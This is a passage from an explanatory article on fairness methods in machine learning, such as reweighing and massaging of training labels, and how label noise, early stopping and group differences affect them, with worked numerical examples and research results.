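The effect of the weights fades slowly, because the training steps shrink as the penalties do. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a specific task, usually takes three or four passes through the data for BERT, but the most heavily weighted versions needed over 100 to settle. The weights may therefore still have an effect after ordinary fine-tuning, and the size of that effect depends on when training stops.

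Their image networks predicted similar shares of each class and also mostly agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted versions agreed on whether a test image showed a cat or a dog. A similar share, 78%, agreed when the networks differed only in their random starting values. Flipping 5% of the training labels at random didn't restore the effect of the weights, because the networks fitted the wrong labels too.

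Even with reweighing, a network that fits all of a small group's training labels can still have a high error rate for that group on new data. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which few blond people are men. They gave each combination of hair colour and gender the same total weight. The narrowest network had a test error rate of 25.6% in its worst group. Wider networks made no training errors, but their test error rate in the worst group rose above 60% even as their average test error fell.

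Sagawa and colleagues explain this as memorisation. A small network can't memorise the blond men, so the weights force it to learn what blond hair looks like. A large network can rely on signs of gender for most people and memorise the few exceptions, which doesn't help it with new blond men. Deleting records from the large groups worked much better than weighting. A large network trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small network trained on all of it.

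Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved such observations more generally in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, where "ERM" means ordinary training without weights. In a linear model that minimises squared errors, each training step adds some combination of the records' attribute values to the model's coefficients, and the weights determine how much each record contributes. If there are more coefficients than records, and no record is a combination of the others, training can reach only one solution that fits every label. Any training that brings the error to zero therefore ends at that solution, whatever the weights.

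Zhai and colleagues trained models on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, weighted training and a method that adjusts the example weights during training all produced the same model. They also proved that very wide neural networks make nearly the same predictions after weighted and unweighted training. The final model still depends on the labels, so massaging would change it. This suggests that massaging has an advantage over reweighing for networks that fit their training data perfectly, although these experiments tested only weighting.

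### Early stopping, penalties and other losses

*Contextures* (2025) repeats the conclusion that weighted training can't improve on ordinary training, because the two produce models that are too similar. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) agree that the effect of the weights fades by the end of training but find a clear benefit near the beginning.

In one experiment, a small network was trained on four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart after 40 steps but needed 183 for the two rare ones. With weights, it learned all four at a similar pace and had made balanced progress by step 70. In a simplified mathematical model, the common classes are easier to learn by a factor equal to the square root of the imbalance, about 3.2 for the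 10-to-1 imbalance here, and weights based on the square root of class frequency cancel this advantage exactly.

Stopping early can preserve the benefit, but the stopping point partly determines how fair the model is. A developer who chooses that point by accuracy alone may stop too late. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also weight by class only, and measure how well the network learns rare classes. Their results support early stopping in general but don't show how much it would reduce a discrimination score.

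Penalties on large coefficients can also preserve the effect, since they stop *a* from growing in the example above. Byrd and Lipton found that such a penalty restored part of the effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, didn't restore it, because it doesn't limit the coefficients. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) reports that strong penalties let a method with changing group weights considerably improve accuracy in the worst group, while slightly lowering average accuracy. Zhai and colleagues prove that the penalty must be strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse.

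This complicates reweighing in particular, because the penalty then affects how much its weights count. Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose the penalty, and there is still no general rule. *STaR-DRO* (2026), which adjusts group weights while fine-tuning a model, recommends a weight decay (a penalty of this kind) between 0.05 and 0.15 for its setting. It also recommends keeping the group weights fixed until the second pass through the data, because early losses are a poor guide to which groups are hard. This doesn't contradict Zhao and Thrampoulidis, whose weights come from class frequencies and are known from the start.

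A third remedy changes the loss. Wang and Chatterji (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that the size of the network isn't to blame. They point instead to losses such as cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, whose penalties shrink exponentially. Suppose the penalty in the example of test scores were 1 divided by the log-odds in favour of the correct label. The total would be

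r / (a(4 − b)) + 1 / (a(b − 2))

Now a divides both terms, so it no longer affects the best boundary. With a weight ratio of 256 to 1, the boundary stays at 2.12 however long training continues. Wang and Chatterji prove that losses whose penalties shrink slowly restore the effect of weights in large linear models, and support this with experiments on neural networks. But avoiding exponentially shrinking penalties isn't always enough, because the proof by Zhai and colleagues covers squared error, whose penalties don't shrink exponentially either.

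*Thumb on the Scale* describes a related option, the vector scaling loss, which treats the model's scores for each class differently and can work where ordinary weights fail. In the example, requiring twice as much distance on the hired applicant's side as on the other would put the boundary permanently at 2.67. All these changes lose part of the original appeal because the developer has to modify the learner as well as the data.

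### Language models

Reweighting is common in work on large language models, though mostly for purposes other than removing discrimination. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls it one of the most prominent tools for improving training data. Developers weight single examples or whole domains, such as code or news, and the survey treats data selection as the special case in which some weights are zero. One method it covers works for models with more than 20 billion parameters. The weights in this work usually depend on an example's quality or usefulness, whereas reweighing uses only its group and label.

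*Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) is closer to the work of Kamiran and Calders, which it cites for its weights. It fine-tunes versions of RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2, with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, to detect biased text about nine demographic characteristics. One set of weights balances the characteristics, and another balances biased and unbiased examples. The aim is to detect bias equally reliably for each characteristic, which differs from making a decision independent of someone's sex or ethnicity.

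*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) learns a weight for each example. The experiments used two image datasets and two text datasets, MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and CivilComments (toxic online comments). Across the four, the method's accuracy in the worst group was on average 1.0 percentage point higher than that of the best earlier method using the same amount of group information. It also outperformed a method that applies weights while training the whole network and needs more group labels.

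There is therefore little evidence that reweighing makes language models less discriminatory. These experiments used models that are small by current standards, and they measured accuracy in the worst-performing group, not whether a model would recommend men and women for jobs at the same rate. A chatbot also produces free text instead of one of two labels, so a developer would first have to decide which outputs count as positive.

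### Image-text models

The evidence is stronger for models that match images with captions. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, trained more than 150 such models, most on a billion image-text pairs from the web. They weighted the data to make perceived gender independent of occupation and to balance the overall numbers of men and women. An image can have many overlapping labels, so a single ratio for each combination of group and label isn't enough. Their algorithm searches for a solution that approximately satisfies all the conditions while keeping the weights close to equal.

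They then kept each example with a probability equal to its weight, which removed about 10% of the data. They preferred this to weighting the examples because earlier studies had found that it tends to work better. They also argue that the fading effect of the weights matters less at this scale, since a model that passes through billions of examples only a few times doesn't fit them all perfectly.

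One test used SigLIP, a later variant of CLIP, trained on 10 billion examples. Given a photograph of a man and one of a woman, the model had to choose which showed a person with a certain occupation, such as a nurse. The table shows the gap between how often it chose the man and how often it chose the woman, for the occupation with the largest gap:

| Photographs | Without balancing | With balancing |
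|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| UTKFace | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| MIAP | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |

Balancing reduced these gaps by 12% to 28%, so most of each gap remained. It did not reduce quality here. Without task-specific training, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, rose from 77.0% to 77.5%. In the earlier CLIP models, balancing improved classification but made it harder to find the right caption for an image. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues attribute this to the loss of images of people, which are rare in classification tests but common in caption tests.

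The timing of the balanced data also mattered. Some models saw balanced data only in the first or last 10% of training. A general tendency to favour "man" or "woman" as a description depended mainly on the most recent data, so a short final stage of balanced training largely corrected it. Links between gender and occupation changed more gradually, depending on how much of the training used balanced data. Fine-tuning a finished model on balanced data is therefore less effective against occupational stereotypes than balancing the data from the start.

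Part of the remaining gap may come from other features. A model can associate pilots with men because cockpits resemble machines, and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tried to make gender independent of such intermediate features too, including computers and briefcases. This reduced the general preference for one gender but weakened the correction for occupations, probably because the algorithm couldn't satisfy all the conditions at once. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) had found a similar limit in image recognition. Models trained on gender-balanced data still revealed more about gender than expected, probably because unlabelled features can't be balanced.

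## Noisy labels near the decision boundary

Kamiran and Calders prefer to change borderline cases in both massaging and preferential sampling. Their reason for massaging is accuracy, but for preferential sampling they make the empirical claim that people close to the decision boundary are "more likely to be discriminated or favored".

The claim is plausible. A recruiter who prefers men can easily reject a woman in a close contest, but rejecting an outstanding woman would attract attention. However, they offer no evidence for the claim. They also refuse to guess which labels are wrong when they measure accuracy, which fits poorly with preferential sampling, a method that depends on such a guess.

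### Three patterns of noise

Suppose the women in a dataset fall into three types, whose attributes give them a 90%, 50% or 20% chance of deserving a positive label. Discrimination turns some deserved positives into negatives, and nobody gets an undeserved positive. If p is the true chance and e is the share of deserved positives lost, then

share of negative labels that are wrong = e × p / (e × p + 1 − p)

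An accurate ranker trained on the records would give each type its recorded positive rate, (1 − e) × p, as its score. The table compares noise that is uniform within the group, noise near the boundary and noise aimed at clearly qualified women:

| Pattern | True chance | Deserved positives lost | Ranker's score | Negative labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 90% | 20% | 72% | 64% |
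| | 50% | 20% | 40% | 17% |
| | 20% | 20% | 16% | 5% |
| Near the boundary | 90% | 2% | 88% | 15% |
| | 50% | 40% | 30% | 29% |
| | 20% | 2% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Aimed at the qualified | 90% | 50% | 45% | 82% |
| | 50% | 2% | 49% | 2% |
| | 20% | 2% | 20% | 0.5% |

Massaging promotes the rejected women with the highest scores first. This is the right order if label noise is uniform, because a rejection is most likely to be an error when the woman's attributes are strong.

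When the noise falls near the boundary, the women most likely to be mislabeled are those with a true chance of 50%. Massaging starts with those who score 88%, so a method that started with the scores closest to 50% would choose better here. Massaging is usually described as working that way, so the borderline assumption, if true, supports the description but not the algorithm itself.

In the last pattern, the bias has lowered the acceptance rate of the best-qualified women to 45%, below the middle type's 49%. Both orders therefore start with the middle type, whose rejections are almost all correct, and pass over the best-qualified women, 82% of whose rejections are wrong.

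### When bias changes the order within a group

Favier and Calders (2024), in *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?*, argue that many fairness methods implicitly assume that bias never reorders people within a group. Under this assumption, if one woman would rank above another in a fair world, she also ranks above her in the records, and bias only changes how people rank relative to members of the other group. Their counterexample is a CV-screening model that favours men. One man writes about himself in the first person and another in the third. The second man's CV repeatedly uses "he", so the model recognises his sex more easily and may rank him above the first.

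*Reranking individuals* (Goethals, Favier and Calders, 2024) proves that the best fair decisions are equivalent to applying a separate cut-off to each group's biased scores if and only if the bias preserves the order of individuals within each group. In the paper's example, men and women with the same education deserve the same score, but the women's scores are 10% lower. With a single cut-off of 50%, a woman needs a fair score of about 56% to pass. Lowering the women's cut-off to 45% removes the disadvantage.

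If the ranker's order within each group is reliable, separate cut-offs for each group would solve the problem without changing any labels. This objection to massaging is weaker for Kamiran and Calders, who rule out separate cut-offs in the final classifier. If the order is unreliable, massaging may promote the wrong women.

A ranker can also disturb the order by itself. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) models biased evaluations of applications and derives how much a model favours an application that presents as male over the same application presenting as female:

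bias = bias when trained on true labels + 2b × change in the probability of being male

Here 2b is the average advantage that the biased labels give to men, and the probability is the one that the application's features imply. Suppose evaluators add 5 points to every man's mark and subtract 5 from every woman's, so that b = 5. A model without access to the applicant's sex subtracts 1 point from a woman whose application has a 40% chance of being a man's, and 4 points from a woman whose application has a 10% chance. The evaluators subtracted the same amount from both women, but the model's deductions differ by 3 points. A model with access to sex can subtract 5 points from both, so there is good reason to let the ranker use the sensitive attribute even if the final classifier may not.

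### When the ranker memorises its labels

In the massaging algorithm, the ranker scores the same records it trained on, so each person's own label affects her score.

A ranker that memorises every label can't order the candidates. Partial memorisation is harder to notice. Suppose a rejected woman closely resembles many hired people. A partly grown decision tree may put her in a leaf of her own and score her at 0%, while leaving another rejected woman in a mixed leaf with a score of 40%. Massaging would then promote the second woman, even though the first woman's rejection is more suspicious.

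Held-out scores prevent this. One splits the records into, say, ten folds, trains the ranker on nine, scores the tenth, and repeats until every record has a score. No record's label then affects its own score. The ten rankers may use slightly different scales, but averaging over several random splits reduces that problem.

Held-out scoring doesn't remove the bias, because the other nine folds come from the same employer. In the last pattern of the table, the best-qualified women would still score about 45%, even with training and scoring fully separated.

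### Arbitrary choices at the cut-off

Massaging stops after M promotions, and the next woman on the list may have almost the same score as the last one promoted. Suppose M is 50, scores near the cutoff are 0.1 percentage points apart, and training on a slightly different sample shifts each score at random, with a standard deviation of 2 points. About eight of the 50 women would then lose their promotion to eight others. The discrimination score of the labels is zero with either list, so it does not show that the choice was partly due to chance.

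In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) looked for such arbitrariness in methods that reach similar accuracy and fairness. On five datasets, they recorded whose predictions each method changed compared with an ordinary model. Of the people whose predictions changed under at least one method, less than 9% had predictions that changed under all of them. This measure is strict, since a person is excluded if even one method leaves their prediction unchanged, but the overlap is still very small.

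They also ran each method ten times. These are the results for demographic parity on Census Income:

| Method | Predictions changed on average | Changed in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping uncertain predictions | 11.17% | 11.17% |
| Separate cut-offs | 8.57% | 8.49% |
| Adversarial training | 11.55% | 4.15% |
| Learning a fair representation of the data | 11.66% | 2.40% |
| Fairness constraints in training | 18.89% | 0.06% |

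The results depend on the dataset as well as the method. On COMPAS, the method with fairness constraints changed 31.12% of predictions on average, and 29.70% of predictions changed in every run.

Krco and colleagues did not test massaging. With a deterministic ranker such as naive Bayes, massaging would relabel the same records every time, just as the first method in the table changes the same predictions. This repeatability doesn't justify the choice of records, because a nearest-neighbour ranker could produce a different list from the same data, and Kamiran and Calders give no rule for choosing between the two rankers.

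*Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024) finds that most methods for reducing bias also make individual predictions depend more on which of several equally good models a developer happens to choose. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that decisions that depend on such a choice are hard to justify on their merits.

Changing some people's training labels can change a model's prediction for someone else. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, searched for small sets of training labels that, if flipped, would change a network's prediction for one person. They estimated each label's influence with a linear regression, in which a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and also looked for training records that activated similar parts of the network to that person's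 record. They then flipped the most promising labels and retrained the network. In tests on more than 1,100 people from seven datasets, a few flips were often enough to change the prediction, including for some people far from the decision boundary.

Kim and colleagues chose the labels to produce this effect, so a typical flip has a much smaller one. But massaging changes 4,212 labels on Census Income.

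### Why a perfect ranker still leaves errors

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and half of each group deserves a positive label. All the men's labels are correct, but 100 women who deserve positive labels have negative ones. The data therefore contain 400 women and 500 men with positive labels, which gives a discrimination score of 10%, and massaging changes the labels of M = 50 pairs.

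Let q be the share of the promoted women who deserved a positive label. Massaging corrects 50q labels and gives 50 × (1 − q) women a positive label they did not deserve. It also demotes 50 men, all of them wrongly. The number of wrong labels afterwards is

100 − 50q + 50 × (1 − q) + 50 = 200 − 100q

| Choice of women | q | Wrong labels among women | Wrong labels among men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
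| No massaging | – | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Always wrong | 0 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Random | 1/6 | 133 | 50 | 183 |
| Right half the time | 1/2 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Perfect | 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Even with a perfect ranker, massaging leaves as many wrong labels as there were at the start, because it keeps the number of positive labels constant. The records contain 900 positive labels, but 1,000 people deserve one, so at least 100 labels must be wrong. Massaging moves half of these errors from the women to the men, and any mistake in choosing which women to relabel adds to the total.

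Massaging works much better if the discrimination gave wrong positive labels to as many men as it gave wrong negative labels to women. Suppose that 50 deserving women had negative labels and 50 undeserving men had positive ones. The discrimination score would again be 10% and M would be 50, but massaging with a perfect ranker would now correct every wrong label. In general, massaging reduces the number of wrong labels only if more than half of its changes, counting both promotions and demotions, are correct.

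Promoting 100 women and demoting nobody would also close the gap in the original example, and with a perfect ranker, the resulting labels would contain no errors. An employer with exactly 900 jobs couldn't follow those labels directly, but could train a model on them and hire the 900 people with the highest scores.

### Massaging on bank fraud data

*Fair-OBNC* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2024) tested massaging on records whose correct labels were known. The records were bank account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent. The study compared applicants aged 50 or over with younger ones, two groups of roughly the same size. A positive label here means fraud, so it is bad for the applicant.

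They first shuffled the age column, so that age group had no connection with fraud or any other attribute. Then they added noise to the older group only. In one version, they relabelled 5%, 10% or 20% of the legitimate older applicants as fraud and compared three ways of correcting the labels. The table gives the share of all labels that were correct afterwards. The first row follows from the group sizes and the amount of noise.

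| Method | 5% noise | 10% noise | 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 97.5% | 95.0% | 90.1% |
| Massaging | 97.4% | 94.9% | 89.9% |
| OBNC | 75.2% | 77.3% | 81.3% |
| Fair-OBNC | 97.9% | 96.1% | 92.4% |

At every noise level, massaging did about as well as leaving the labels alone, as expected from the example of 2,000 people. With 20% noise, it moved about half of the wrong fraud labels from older applicants to younger ones, whose labels had been clean. Afterward, 10.2% of the legitimate older applicants and 10.1% of the legitimate younger applicants had fraud labels.

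Massaging removed about half of the older group's fraud labels but only 6% of the genuine ones, so the ranker distinguished real fraud from noise quite well. The harm came from the fraud labels that massaging added to the younger group in exchange, which were all false because the younger applicants' original labels were all correct.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' method, Fair-OBNC, left false fraud labels on 11.3% of legitimate older applicants and 3.8% of legitimate younger ones. It also erased 24% of the correct fraud labels in the older group. Because fraud is so rare, losing those labels hardly changes the share of correct labels, but it would matter to a bank.

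They then trained models on the corrected labels and flagged the 1% of applicants with the highest scores. After massaging, the models flagged only younger applicants at every noise level, so the ratio of the two groups' flagging rates fell to zero. Under demographic parity, this ratio is 1.

This happens because massaging chose the highest-scoring younger applicants to relabel as fraud, so nearly all younger applicants with suspicious attributes now had fraud labels. Among older applicants with the same attributes, the noise had flipped only one in five labels at random, and most were still negative. A model that knows the applicant's age group therefore gives the younger applicants much higher scores. With 20% noise, the relabeled younger applicants made up about 5% of all applicants, more than enough to fill the top 1%.

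In the shuffled data, only the age group itself carried information about age, so the models must have used it, which Kamiran and Calders do not allow in a final classifier. Without it, the models would have flagged both groups at about the same rate. The result is therefore a reason not to combine massaging with a model that uses the sensitive attribute, especially when the model selects very few people.

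The experiment also doesn't test the assumption that false labels are concentrated near the decision boundary, because every legitimate older applicant had the same chance of a false label. Massaging would still have failed if they had been concentrated there, because its changes to the younger group's labels would still have been wrong.

### Correcting the labels that models contradict

OBNC, short for Ordering-Based Noise Correction, starts from the opposite idea to the borderline assumption: a label is most suspicious when a model confidently disagrees with it. The method trains many classifiers on random samples of the data and lets them vote on each record. If v classifiers vote and v_y of them agree with the recorded label, the margin is

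margin = (2 × v_y − v) / v

If only 10 out of 100 classifiers agree with the label, the margin is −0.8. Among the records whose label most classifiers disagree with, OBNC flips a fixed number of labels, starting with the most negative margin. In the fraud experiment it flipped about 27% of all labels on average, far more than were wrong, and removed more than 90% of the genuine fraud labels. This explains its poor results in the table.

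Fair-OBNC keeps the order but flips a label only if that narrows the gap between the groups. It stops when the gap is small enough, when it reaches a maximum number of flips, or when the remaining margins are too small. It can leave the sensitive attribute out of the voting models. Because it doesn't have to flip labels in pairs, it can stop changing the younger group's labels when the models no longer contradict them.

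Massaging lies between the two ideas. It first relabels the rejected women whose ranker scores conflict most strongly with their rejection. If M is large, it runs out of such women and goes on to relabel borderline cases whose scores are consistent with rejection.

Starting with the rejections that most contradict the model's scores is the right rule under uniform noise, because 64% of the rejections among the best-qualified women in the earlier table are wrong. It's the wrong rule under noise near the boundary, because a well-qualified woman's rejection is more likely to have a legitimate reason that the data don't contain. When the noise targets the best-qualified women, the rule would be right if the model still gave them high scores, but their scores of 45% no longer contradict their rejections.

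One way around this is to train a classifier only on the favoured group, as *FAIRLABEL* does (Sengamedu and Pham, 2023). The method then applies the classifier to the deprived group and changes negative labels to positive where the classifier predicts a positive one. A classifier trained on men with correct labels would give the best-qualified women in the table a score of 90%, so the method would change their rejections to acceptances.

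In tests on artificial data, this method flipped 86.7% of the labels that should have been flipped, compared with 71.9% for a classifier trained on both groups, but it also made slightly more wrong flips. The method assumes that the favoured group's labels are correct and that the same attributes justify the same outcome in both groups. An optional second step trains a classifier on the deprived group and uses it to demote members of the favoured group, which would help if some of them had received positive labels they didn't deserve.

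When a model confidently contradicts a label, the label is not always wrong. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection*, note that a record may be hard to predict because its label is wrong, the case is ambiguous or the person is unusual. Their method selects training records instead of changing labels. It gives priority to records that the current model predicts badly but a separate, pretrained model predicts well, with an adjustment for bias in the pretrained model. If both models disagree with a label, the label is more likely to be wrong, so the record gets a lower priority. Leaving labels unchanged avoids false corrections, but the method needs a pretrained model that suits the task, and the experiments were mostly on images.

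### Noise in the weights

Reweighing needs no ranker, but wrong labels distort its weights. In the example of 2,000 people, correct labels would show no gap, so every weight would be 1. The recorded labels produce these weights instead:

| Records | Number | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, + | 400 | 1.125 | 450 |
| Women, − | 600 | 0.917 | 550 |
| Men, + | 500 | 0.9 | 450 |
| Men, − | 500 | 1.1 | 550 |

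After reweighing, the 100 wrong labels keep 92% of their weight. The men's labels were correct and half of them were positive, but positive labels now make up only 45% of the men's total weight. Like massaging, reweighing shifts part of the error to the men.

Noise also distorts the weights when it affects both groups equally. Suppose the correct positive rates are 50% and 30%, and a random 10% of all labels are wrong. The recorded rates are then 50% and 34%, so both reweighing and massaging would adjust for a gap of 16 points instead of 20.

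Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, use a correction based on the noise itself. Let ε⁺ be the share of a group's true positives with a negative label, and ε⁻ the share of its true negatives with a positive one. For a record with a positive label, they replace the usual penalty with

((1 − ε⁻) × penalty for a positive − ε⁺ × penalty for a negative) / (1 − ε⁺ − ε⁻)

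and they swap the signs for a record with a negative label. For the women, ε⁺ is 100/500 = 0.2 and ε⁻ is 0. Each woman with a positive label therefore counts as 1.25 positives and −0.25 negatives, while each woman with a negative label counts as one negative. The 1,000 women then count as 500 positives and 600 − 100 = 500 negatives, which are the correct totals, and the men's records stay as they are.

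The method is harder to apply than reweighing because it needs both noise rates for each group, while reweighing needs only the recorded counts. Wang and colleagues estimate the rates from the data. They also adapt a second loss function that needs less information, mainly the value of 1 − ε⁺ − ε⁻ in each group.

### Fairness measures under noise

A developer who checks the finished model against noisy labels can misjudge its fairness. In the example, a perfect classifier would accept the 500 deserving women and the 500 deserving men. But 100 of those women have negative labels, so they would count as false positives. The false positive rate would be 17% for women (100 of the 600 with negative labels) and 0% for men, so the classifier seems to violate equal error rates even though all its decisions are correct. Its discrimination score is still zero, because that score depends only on predictions.

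Wang and colleagues prove that enforcing equal true positive rates on noisy labels can ruin a classifier. Suppose two groups are identical except that a random share of one group's labels has been flipped. In the noisy group, some people labeled positive are really negatives, so the measured true positive rate is a mixture of the true and false positive rates. In the clean group, it is the actual true positive rate. If the classifier treats the groups alike, the measured rates can be equal only if it accepts positives and negatives equally often, which makes it useless.

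They demonstrated the problem on Census Income by flipping 30% of the women's labels. The figures imply that low income is the positive class here:

| | Without the constraint | With equal true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, women | 91.6% | 88.3% |
| Accuracy, men | 80.4% | 73.0% |
| False positive rate, women | 53.4% | 78.1% |
| False positive rate, men | 46.8% | 84.3% |

The men lost more accuracy than the women, although only the women's labels were noisy.

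A second theorem concerns a classifier with equal error rates on the noisy labels. It gives the gap that remains on the correct labels:

true gap in true positive rates = (measured true positive rate − measured false positive rate) × difference in ε⁺ between the groups

If the measured rates are 70% and 20%, and one group has an ε⁺ of 20% while the other has none, the hidden gap is 10 points. The proof assumes that a prediction depends on the true label only through the recorded one. A good classifier breaks this assumption because it can recognise a deserving woman whose label is wrong. For the perfect classifier above, the formula behind the theorem gives the women a true positive rate of 83%, when the actual rate is 100%. The theorem is therefore more useful as a warning that a gap may be hidden than as a way to calculate its size.

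### Noise that depends on the individual case

In most of these experiments, everyone with the same group and label is equally likely to be mislabeled. Real recruiters may treat a mother differently from a childless woman, or a close decision differently from an easy one.

*GFLC* aims at such noise and combines both ideas about suspicious labels. It gives each record a priority for correction:

priority = 0.2 × uncertainty + 0.6 × disagreement with neighbours + 0.2 × gain in parity

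The first term favours borderline cases. The second favours records whose labels differ from those of their ten most similar records, with more weight on closer neighbours. Before calculating this term, the method strengthens links within tightly connected clusters of records and weakens links between clusters. The third term favours label flips that bring the groups' positive rates closer together.

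GFLC uses the same bank data as Fair-OBNC, with noise in both kinds of label for the older group. The final models had the following AUC on clean test data:

| Method | 5% noise | 10% noise | 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFLC | 0.874 | 0.843 | 0.799 |
| Fair-OBNC | 0.813 | 0.783 | 0.752 |

GFLC also kept the parity ratio close to 1 at every cut-off, whereas Fair-OBNC's fell towards zero at high cut-offs. But the comparison favours GFLC, which used one fixed set of parameters, while Fair-OBNC's results are averages over 50 random settings, good and bad. The paper describes the noise as "instance-dependent", but the experiment again flipped labels at a uniform rate within one group, so it doesn't show whether the mixture of rules would find discrimination that depends on the individual case.

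GFLC also describes a method by Tjandra and Wiens (2023) that learns the pattern of label errors from a small part of the data whose labels have been checked. In their medical setting, an expert checks them, for instance by reading patients' charts. The method then uses the pattern to weight all the records in training.

An employer could do something similar by having independent reviewers reconsider a sample of old applications, if the files still contain enough information. In the example of 2,000 people, a random sample of 60 rejected women would contain about ten who deserved the job, while all 60 men in a random sample of hired men would have deserved it. That would suggest promoting women without demoting men. A larger sample, sorted by the ranker's score, could also show whether the wrong rejections were near the decision boundary.

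## Groups that differ for other reasons

Massaging and reweighing remove the whole gap between two groups' rates of positive labels, including any part that discrimination didn't cause. Even if every label is correct, the rates may differ because, for example, men and women apply for different courses or a disease is more common in one group.

### Splitting the gap

Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, explain the problem with an invented university that has two programmes. Medicine is harder to get into than computer science, and 80% of the women apply for it but only 20% of the men. In one version of the example, admissions staff treat the sexes equally within each programme. In the other, they favour men:

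| | Medicine, women | Medicine, men | Computer science, women | Computer science, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Acceptance rate, fair staff | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Acceptance rate, biased staff | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% |

With fair staff, the university accepts 24% of the women and 36% of the men, so the discrimination score is 12% even though nobody has discriminated. With biased staff, it accepts 19% of the women and 41% of the men, and the score is 22%.

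The University of California, Berkeley had a gap of this kind in 1973, when it admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. Comparisons within departments showed a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women, who had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

Žliobaitė and her co-authors call an attribute such as the programme explanatory, and split the gap into a part that it explains and a remainder. They first estimate the acceptance rate that each programme would have had without bias, as the average of its rates for men and women:

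fair rate = (men's rate + women's rate) / 2

The explained gap is the gap that would remain if everyone faced these fair rates:

explained gap = Σ (share of men applying − share of women applying) × fair rate

The sum runs over the programmes. The unexplained gap, which they call "bad discrimination", is the total gap minus the explained gap. With biased staff, the fair rates are 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science, so

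explained gap = (0.2 − 0.8) × 0.20 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.40 = 12%

and the unexplained gap is 22% − 12% = 10%.

The average is a better choice than the recorded rates for all applicants, 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science, because the bias has distorted those rates. Most applicants for medicine are women, so discrimination against women makes medicine look more selective than it is. With the recorded rates, the explained gap would be 15.6%, and more than a third of the discrimination would be counted as a difference between programmes. A model trained without the sex column has the same problem. If it accepts 17% of medical applicants and 43% of computer science applicants regardless of sex, the 15.6% gap remains.

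The average of the men's and women's acceptance rates is exactly the fair rate under the model of discrimination that Žliobaitė and colleagues assume. Applicants have test marks spread evenly from 1 to 100, and the staff add 5 marks for a man and subtract 5 for a woman. Medicine requires a mark above 80, so women need more than 85 and men more than 75, which gives acceptance rates of 15% for women and 25% for men. If the staff had penalised women but given men no bonus, the men's rates would be the fair ones, and the average would be too low.

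### What happens when the whole gap is removed

Suppose someone applies the two standard methods to the university with fair staff, where there is nothing to correct. Both methods bring the overall rate to 30% for each sex. To keep the example simple, the ranker for massaging knows only each applicant's sex and programme:

| Positive rate | Medicine, women | Medicine, men | Computer science, women | Computer science, men |
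|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| After reweighing | 25% | 16% | 47% | 34% |
| After massaging | 20% | 0% | 70% | 38% |

After either method, women have a better rate than men in both programmes. This is reverse discrimination, but the overall discrimination score of zero does not show it. Massaging produces the more extreme result because it concentrates its 60 promotions on women in computer science, who have higher scores than women in medicine, and starts its demotions with men in medicine. A ranker that also used test marks would spread the changes more widely, but equal overall rates would still require an advantage for women in at least one programme.

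The total gap can also point in the wrong direction. Suppose the biased staff make the same decisions, but now 80% of the men and 20% of the women apply for medicine. The university then accepts 31% of the women and 29% of the men. Women appear favoured, although their acceptance rate is 10 points lower than men's in each programme. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined. Reweighing would give accepted women weights below one and make the discrimination worse.

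The same overshoot appeared on real data. Žliobaitė and colleagues applied ordinary massaging and preferential sampling to Census Income, then measured the gap left unexplained by each of the other attributes in turn. The methods created a gap in favour of women when marital status was the explanation, and a smaller one when it was working hours or age. Women in these data work 36.4 hours a week on average and men 42.4, so a correction that ignores hours will tend to make high-income predictions more likely for women than for men who work the same hours. On the Dutch census, the methods overshot when education was the explanation.

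### Local massaging and local preferential sampling

The remedy that Žliobaitė and colleagues propose is to correct each programme separately. Local massaging works as follows:

1. Divide the records by the explanatory attribute.
2. In each part, calculate the fair rate as the average of the two groups' rates.
3. Train a ranker on that part alone.
4. Promote members of the group below the fair rate, and demote members of the group above it, until both groups reach that rate.

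The number of labels to change in a group is its size times the distance between its rate and the fair rate. For the university with biased staff, this gives:

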